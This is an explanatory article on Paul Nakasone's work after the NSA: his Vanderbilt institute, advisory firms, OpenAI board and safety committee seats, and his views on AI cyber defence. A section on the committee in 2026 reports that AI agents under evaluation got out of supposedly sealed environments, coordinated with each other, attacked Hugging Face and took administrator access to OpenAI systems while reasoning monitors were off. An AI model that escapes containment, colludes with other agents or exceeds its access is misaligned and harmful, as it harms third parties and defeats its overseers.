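The institute's main educational result so far is a minor in national security, which undergraduates take alongside their main subject. The institute launched it on 16 September 2025 before a full house, according to Vanderbilt University's *Paul Nakasone*. A student who started the minor as a first-year that autumn would normally graduate in 2029, so it is too early to tell whether it sends more people into government. The institute's description of its work does not include enrolment figures or a budget.

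The institute is small. In August 2026 Vanderbilt listed nine staff, three of them in research jobs, and 12 affiliated faculty. The affiliates include an addiction researcher and a professor of emergency medicine, which fits the promise to involve many subjects, but the list doesn't show how much time each of them gives. One of the four visiting faculty is Edward Cardon, whom Nakasone succeeded at Army Cyber Command.

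The best-documented research from Vanderbilt University's Institute of National Security concerns an archive of Chinese-language documents about GoLaxy, a Chinese firm. According to the institute, the documents show that GoLaxy used AI, mass data collection and networks of automated accounts to shape political opinion, and that it supported influence operations in Hong Kong and Taiwan. The firm had also compiled profiles of 117 members of Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and thought leaders. The profiles are evidence that GoLaxy was interested in these Americans, but they don't establish that it ran campaigns against them. The institute released the documents, so other researchers can check its reading of them.

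The institute's Wicked Problems Lab released the archive, and the institute has since received outside funding. In October 2025 Laurel and Cliff Asness, parents of a Vanderbilt student, gave $11.25 million, according to The Vanderbilt Hustler's *Vanderbilt Institute of National Security*. The institute shares that gift with a centre for autism and innovation. In February 2026 Vanderbilt University announced a two-year, $2.5 million grant from the Hewlett Foundation for the lab and other research, including a project called the Synthetic Information Filtering Testbed.

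The annual Summit on Modern Conflict and Emerging Threats, which now bears the Asness name, is older than the institute and was one of the reasons for creating it. Nakasone opened the fifth summit in April 2026 with the words "Davos. Munich. Nashville.", according to Small Wars Journal's *Davos, Munich, Nashville* (2026), an article that argues for the event's importance. The comparison with the world's best-known economic and security conferences is an ambition, though the summit does draw senior people. The Cipher Brief's *CIG Recommends* listed General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, among the 2026 speakers. In the separate speaker series, Nakasone has interviewed Stanley McChrystal, a retired American general, and Richard Moore, a former head of Britain's foreign intelligence service.

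Vanderbilt promotes these events as "a trusted, neutral space outside the Beltway", meaning away from official Washington. The institute can be neutral between political parties, but it exists to help keep the United States secure, and its best-known guests have spent their careers in the armed forces or intelligence. Someone who thinks universities should keep their distance from the military and intelligence agencies would probably not find the setting neutral.

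Of the institute's aims, advising has the fewest public results. In May 2024 Vanderbilt promised that faculty and students would advise national security leaders on classified and unclassified projects. In the institute's later description, written for students, "advise" means mentoring and career help. The university may have reworded the aim for a different audience or scaled back the plan. If the classified work goes ahead, it will be hard to reconcile with Vanderbilt's commitment to open debate, because most colleagues will be unable to read or criticise it.

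Nakasone was still leading the institute with Adams, its executive director, when Vanderbilt advertised the institute's first Washington conference, set for 18 November 2026. The institute planned to use the conference to launch a national competition, with $20,000 in prizes, in which teams of undergraduates plan how soldiers, drones and autonomous systems could work together on a mission. The teams are to defend their plans at the 2027 summit.

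### Company posts and the Nakasone Group

Nakasone has held other positions throughout his time at the institute. The boards of Saint John's and its partner college approved him as a trustee on 10 May 2024 for a term starting on 1 July. Axios' *Former NSA director joins cyber VC fund* (2024) reported that on 1 August he joined Ballistic Ventures, which invests in cybersecurity companies. He was to assess the firm's investments and advise the companies it backs, according to SecurityWeek's *Former NSA Director Paul Nakasone Joins Ballistic Ventures as Strategic Advisor*.

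Accrete, an AI company that works on countering hostile influence campaigns, announced on 25 August 2025 that Nakasone had become a strategic adviser to its board. According to Intelligence Community News' *Paul Nakasone joins Accrete as strategic board advisor*, he was by then also on the boards of WitnessAI, an AI security company, and Neuberger Berman's mutual funds. It is unclear when he joined those two boards.

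Nakasone's post at Accrete overlaps with the institute's research. The Wicked Problems Lab studies foreign influence campaigns, and Accrete has a commercial interest in how seriously its customers take them. The connection is worth disclosing whenever Nakasone speaks about the subject, though it is no reason to doubt the GoLaxy documents, which people can read for themselves.

Nakasone's own security consultancy, the Nakasone Group, has even closer ties to Vanderbilt. Its chief executive, Brett Goldstein, is a research professor there and advises the chancellor on national security. Goldstein is also a former director of the Defense Digital Service, a Pentagon technology team. Nakasone, who is the firm's founder and chairman, announced it on 20 August 2026. *Nakasone Unveils National Security Advisory Firm* (Edwards, 2026) lists its intended clients as government leaders, corporations and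 prominent families. The firm offers them cyber defence, protection while travelling, help against fraud and impersonation, and private briefings.

Capps (2026), in *VU INS Founding Director Nakasone also building-out national security advisory practice*, found that most of the advisers on the firm's website had previously taken part in the institute's summit. Nakasone told Capps through a spokesperson that the institute was "entirely separate" and that he had not acted on his idea for a firm until well after the institute was running. Delaware records support that timing, showing that the firm registered there on 1 June 2026, nearly two years after the institute opened. However, Nakasone and Goldstein both hold posts at Vanderbilt while running the firm, and an invitation to the summit could help them recruit an adviser or win a client.

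## Joining OpenAI's board and overseeing AI safety and security

OpenAI named Nakasone to its board on 13 June 2024, about ten weeks after he formally left the Army. The company was still rebuilding the board. In November 2023 the directors had abruptly fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and most of them lost their own seats when he returned days later. In March 2024 the company added three directors and gave Altman his seat back (OpenAI, 2024). Fortune's *OpenAI just beefed up its security credibility* (2024) connects Nakasone's appointment to the upheaval of November.

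OpenAI (2024) wanted Nakasone's help in protecting its training computers, customers' data and model weights from hackers. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, so a thief who copies them has the model and can ignore any limits the company places on its use. OpenAI also hoped he would help it understand how AI could detect and respond to attacks on institutions such as hospitals, schools and banks. Nakasone said the company's commitment to its mission closely matched his own values and experience in public service. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, benefits everyone.

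Nakasone's career prepared him well for overseeing security, since few people had spent as long dealing with hackers who work for foreign governments. He had less preparation for judging whether an AI model might do harm without a thief or hacker being involved, which is a large part of what AI companies mean by safety. He had started the NSA's AI Security Center only four months before he left the agency.

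### Surveillance and the move from government to industry

Edward Snowden, who leaked NSA documents in 2013, told people never to trust OpenAI or its products. *Edward Snowden eviscerates OpenAI’s decision* (Roytburg, 2024) quoted him calling Nakasone's appointment "a willful, calculated betrayal of the rights of every person on earth". Snowden said there was only one reason to put an NSA director on a board, presumably meaning that OpenAI would help the agency spy on its users.

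Nakasone's seat on the board adds little to the government's ability to get OpenAI's data. Directors do not normally handle customers' conversations, and the government can seek a court order for a company's records whoever its directors are. The NSA could plausibly find the data useful, since people tell ChatGPT private things and the agency under Nakasone bought records of Americans' internet traffic from brokers, but Snowden offered no evidence of an arrangement. His worry is more plausible in a milder form, that a board with a former NSA director might cooperate more readily with informal government requests, though outsiders would have trouble finding out.

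Mark Warner, then the Democratic chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, called Nakasone a "huge get" for OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds former NSA chief to its board*. He praised Nakasone's knowledge of cybersecurity, election security and China. Warner's praise is good evidence of Nakasone's competence, but it does not address concerns about surveillance.

Nakasone was one of several former security officials to work with OpenAI. Rob Joyce, who had run the NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate under him, was already advising the company. In November 2026 OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, a former Army secretary, as an adviser on national security. OpenAI has good reason to hire former officials, because they know how foreign hackers work and foreign governments want to steal its technology. They also know the people who award government contracts. OpenAI has a contract with the Pentagon,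 and Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the company's restructuring, has asked OpenAI to reveal whether its safety committee reviewed the contract.

Some former employees, including Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on long-term safety, accused the company of putting speed ahead of safety. Someone who agreed with them could suspect that OpenAI had appointed a well-known general to gain credibility. Whether that was fair depended on the powers of Nakasone's committee, which in June 2024 could only advise.

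### How the Safety and Security Committee gained its powers

The board had formed the Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024. The committee had 90 days to review the company's safeguards, after which it would make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Bret Taylor, the board's chair, led it. The other directors on it were Altman; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive. Five senior OpenAI staff were also members. Altman was therefore helping to review his own company's work and would also receive the recommendations as a board member. Nakasone joined 16 days into the review.

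On 16 September, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the committee would become an independent oversight body under Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI (2024) had added him to the board in August for his expertise in AI safety. TIME reported that Altman, Taylor and the staff members left the committee, while Nakasone stayed on with Kolter, D'Angelo and Seligman. By February 2025, OpenAI (2025) was telling governments that the committee could delay a major release until safety concerns were resolved.

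OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which controls a for-profit company called OpenAI Group. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had to be satisfied first, and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the committee's position in some detail:

- The committee belongs to the Foundation, and a contract gives it an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security.
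- It can halt the release of a model even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company, but can attend its board meetings as an observer.

This is much more than the advisory role Nakasone accepted in 2024. The main uncertainty is how far the right of approval reaches. As Not For Private Gain pointed out, OpenAI has not published the contract or explained what it counts as a safety and security decision. A veto over releases is fairly easy to understand, but it is less clear whether the committee must also approve, for example, how engineers isolate a model during testing.

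### His seats at the end of 2026

Nakasone appears to be a director of the Foundation, a director of OpenAI Group and a member of the committee. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Our structure* listed him on the Foundation's board and put all of the Foundation's directors except Kolter on the company's board as well. CyberScoop still described him as an OpenAI director in October. The evidence for his committee seat is older and comes from 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with the lawyer Tyler Whitmer, which named him as one of the committee's four members after the October 2025 agreement.

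| Committee member | Foundation board | OpenAI Group board |
|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter (chair) | Director | Non-voting observer |
| Adam D'Angelo | Director | Director |
| Paul Nakasone | Director | Director |
| Nicole Seligman | Director | Director |
| Paul Christiano (from September 2026) | Director | Non-voting observer |

So most of the people who can stop a release also help direct the company planning it. Under the agreement, they must disregard shareholders' interests when they deal with safety, which is hard to do right after a meeting about the company's finances. The overlap may become more uncomfortable as the company prepares to go public. In July 2026 two bank chief executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards, which Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, interpreted as preparation for a listing. The Foundation also has money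 at stake, since its 26% holding was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring.

### The committee in 2026

Whitmer doubted that part-time directors would stand up to commercial pressure. In May 2026, Kolter gave some evidence to the contrary when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. He said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that it had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back. He did not give details of the two requests, and he spoke about the committee as a whole, so his testimony does not show what Nakasone argued for.

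The hardest test came that summer, when OpenAI was evaluating its models' hacking abilities in what it believed were sealed environments. About 1,200 AI agents, meaning copies of models that carry out tasks on their own, found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, running code on its servers, stealing credentials and copying private code. Agents also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and reported it to the police.

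Most of these details come from a report by Not For Private Gain that Whitmer co-wrote, so the report and his interview should not count as independent criticism. But the report draws heavily on OpenAI's account of the incident. OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June and advised that there was no need to stop it. The company was not running its monitors of the models' reasoning on those evaluations.

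This was close to Nakasone's field, because the agents behaved much like an insider threat, starting with legitimate access and using it to get more. A power to halt releases would not have helped, because the models involved were still in testing. But the committee's job also includes overseeing how OpenAI develops models, so the incident was within its responsibilities. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation. It is not publicly known whether the committee had heard about the earlier warning signs, or what Nakasone did once he knew. The coalition also found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. Without staff, part-time directors would find it difficult to notice such signs unless someone told them.

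Paul Christiano joined the committee in September. He brought expertise that Nakasone lacks, having led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and founded the Alignment Research Center. The OpenAI Foundation made him a director of the nonprofit only, which appears to fulfill a promise in the California agreement to have a second such director within a year. In Christiano (2026), *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, but warned that these numbers were rough and subjective. He did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to make the risk acceptable, and he asked the public to judge AI companies by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

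By that standard, there is little in the events that followed to judge Nakasone on. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests. The committee had the power to stop the release, but there is no public record of it taking part in the decision. Kolter testified four months earlier, so the two delays in his testimony cannot include this one.

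On 9 October OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for breaking its rules on sensitive information. The Associated Press reported that the three disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models. The dispute involves both of the committee's responsibilities, security and safety, because protecting company secrets can conflict with the freedom to raise safety concerns. In mid-November OpenAI announced that METR and three other groups, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, would work inside the company as assessors. They can publish their findings independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

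Neither the committee nor Nakasone has a documented role in the dismissals or the agreements with the assessors, though either may have had an undocumented one. Boards rarely publish their discussions, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether a director objected strongly in private or said nothing.

### His views on AI and the talk of 6 October 2026

Nakasone has said more in public about using AI to defend networks than about overseeing OpenAI. By March 2026, Axios reported, he was arguing that defenders should improve their code and protections "not once, but all the time" instead of reacting to one incident at a time. This approach applies persistent engagement, his policy at Cyber Command, to software maintenance.

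He spoke at greater length on 6 October 2026 at ThreatCon1, a conference run by the security company VulnCheck. *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is 'probably needed'* (Otto, 2026) describes his reaction to reports that the NSA was creating five organisations, for AI, China, cybersecurity, combat support and global intelligence. Nakasone said it was hard to imagine the agency not changing when the world had changed so much, but that the result would depend on how its leaders carried out the plan. His approval fits his long-standing view of China as a leading cyber threat, though he endorsed the need for change more than this particular design.

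He also worried about who would do the work. He said the government's national security workforce had an average age of 47, with half over 50 and 10% under 30. That is five people over 50 for each one under 30, a more plausible ratio than the 16 to one he gave in 2024.

Nakasone's main point about AI was that defenders have less time to respond. After breaking into one computer, an intruder usually tries to spread to others on the same network. He cited data from the security company CrowdStrike showing that this took hours in 2018 and an average of 29 minutes in 2025. He compared that with an old rule that allowed defenders one minute to notice an intrusion, 10 to decide what to do and 60 to do it.

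If those steps follow one another, the defenders finish after 71 minutes, 42 minutes after the average intruder has started to spread. If 60 minutes is the limit for the whole response, they are still 31 minutes late. Defenders who completed the first two steps on time would have 18 minutes left to act instead of 60, and using all 18 would be too slow against intruders who are faster than average. A late response can still limit the damage, since an intruder who has started to spread may not yet have stolen everything on the network. Nakasone blamed AI for the change, but comparing 2018 with 2025 does not show how much of it AI caused. OpenAI failed for a week to recognise its own models' attack, which suggests that noticing an attack within a minute is the harder part of the rule.

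### The "defender's window"

Nakasone nevertheless thought defenders were ahead for now. "I think there's a defender's window right now within AI", he said, because adversaries had not yet made full use of AI against critical infrastructure and other sensitive targets. Otto linked the phrase to a 1 October Washington Post opinion article about government working with companies on AI and cybersecurity. Otto did not name the article's author, so its proposals may not be Nakasone's.

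More than 100 companies, including OpenAI, had already used the phrase in an August open letter calling for a surge in AI-powered defence, according to Otto (2026), in *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense*. Two weeks after the talk, it appeared again in OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which called the advantage "potentially temporary". Nakasone's opinion therefore matched that of a company that he helps to direct and that would benefit if governments bought more AI for defence, which is a reason to look for support for it elsewhere.

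AI companies can give their strongest models to trusted defenders before anyone else, so that the defenders can find flaws in their own software first. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, agreed that restricting access in this way gives defenders a head start. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), an assessment for Congress, found that AI helps defenders spot weaknesses in source code and search large amounts of network data quickly.

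But once a flaw is found, somebody still has to write a repair, test it and install it on every affected machine, while an attacker may need only one machine that hasn't been updated. Three security experts warned in March 2026 that AI was finding flaws faster than anyone could fix them, as Otto (2026) reported in *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*. Ee and Kraprayoon expected defenders to waste their head start unless someone sorted the flaws by urgency and got the fixes to the people who needed them.

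Attackers are also using AI. GAO described a low-skilled attacker who used commercial AI services in a widespread attack in February 2026 and got in with stolen passwords where the owners had not set up a second login check. In June, investigators found a group using several AI agents to test whether its malware could get past security products. Both cases show that the advantage is far from complete, though neither disproves Nakasone's claim that adversaries had not yet used AI's full capacity.

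The window is probably real for large software companies that have early access to the best models and enough engineers to act on what they find. It is much less useful to a small hospital that already struggles to install updates. Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, said in September that governments were "buying time" and that AI had exposed old security problems instead of creating new ones (Starks, 2026, *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*). If he is right, much of that hospital's work is ordinary maintenance. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, urged organisations to strengthen their defences within months.
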